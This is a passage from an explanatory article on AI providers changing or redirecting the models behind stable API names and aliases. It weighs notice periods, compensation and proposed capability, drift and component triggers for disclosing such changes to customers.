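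Google says stable models "usually don't change" and gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its release notes that requests for that model were now going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the same announcement, it redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for 56 days and whose introductory price was due to last until the end of December. The amount of warning Google gives varies widely, and customers of Gemini 2.0 Flash got more than three months.

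All three companies also offer aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog* says the company will regularly update the model behind the alias chat-latest, and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production instead. A customer who uses such an alias for an important workflow has effectively agreed to unannounced changes.

### What a contract could add

Two weeks' notice would be enough for the refund shop, which repaired its agent in two days. A hospital that needs formal approval for every new model might need six months. In either case, notice is most useful if the old and new models are available at the same time, so the customer can run its cases on both.

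Compensation is less useful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's retirement pages don't mention credits for customers whose results get worse. Even if the provider refunded a full day's fees, the shop would get $840, about half of what the extra wrong decisions cost it per day. The provider and the shop would also have to agree on how much worse the results were, but only the shop knows the right answers.

A contract that required notice before every change would harm customers by delaying repairs when something broke. If Anthropic had been required to give 60 days' notice in 2025, its engineers would have had to leave requests going to the wrong servers for another two months. The requirement would also keep providers from stopping attacks quickly.

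A fairer contract would require the provider to give notice before planned model replacements, but let it make urgent repairs immediately as long as it tells customers soon afterwards, perhaps within a day. The shop is probably too small to negotiate this, but it can choose a provider with good published terms. Larger customers or regulators could ask for more.

### Three triggers for disclosure

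Laws and codes on AI often require providers to report a "material" or "substantial" change without defining one clearly. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace these words:

| Trigger | When it applies | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results move beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
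| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the router, tool access or the reasoning budget | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative, and leave open the hard questions of which behaviours should count and how to calibrate the drift threshold. The shop's fault affected 4% of its cases and a much smaller share of everything the provider's customers do. A drift threshold low enough to catch it would probably require constant disclosures.

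The capability trigger would almost certainly have missed that fault, because a model that applies rules more literally might well score higher on public benchmarks. The component trigger would have covered it if the provider had changed a filter or the system prompt. A small change to the weights might not have met any of the three definitions.

Abraham and Bucknall also concede that providers could game the thresholds by keeping results steady on the test prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Outsiders would need permission to test, so Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest.

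The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on what the provider did rather than on a score. It would also have been useful in August 2025, when a routine change to Anthropic's servers made its routing fault much worse. If Anthropic had published a dated log of such changes, customers could themselves have connected that change with the jump in complaints.

Providers would probably resist all this, as Abraham and Bucknall expect, because it adds costs, invites audits and limits their freedom to make changes. They could reasonably object that a large provider changes its systems so often that nobody would read the log. But the refund shop would only need to search it after an alarm, for the 24 hours between the last good test and the first bad one.
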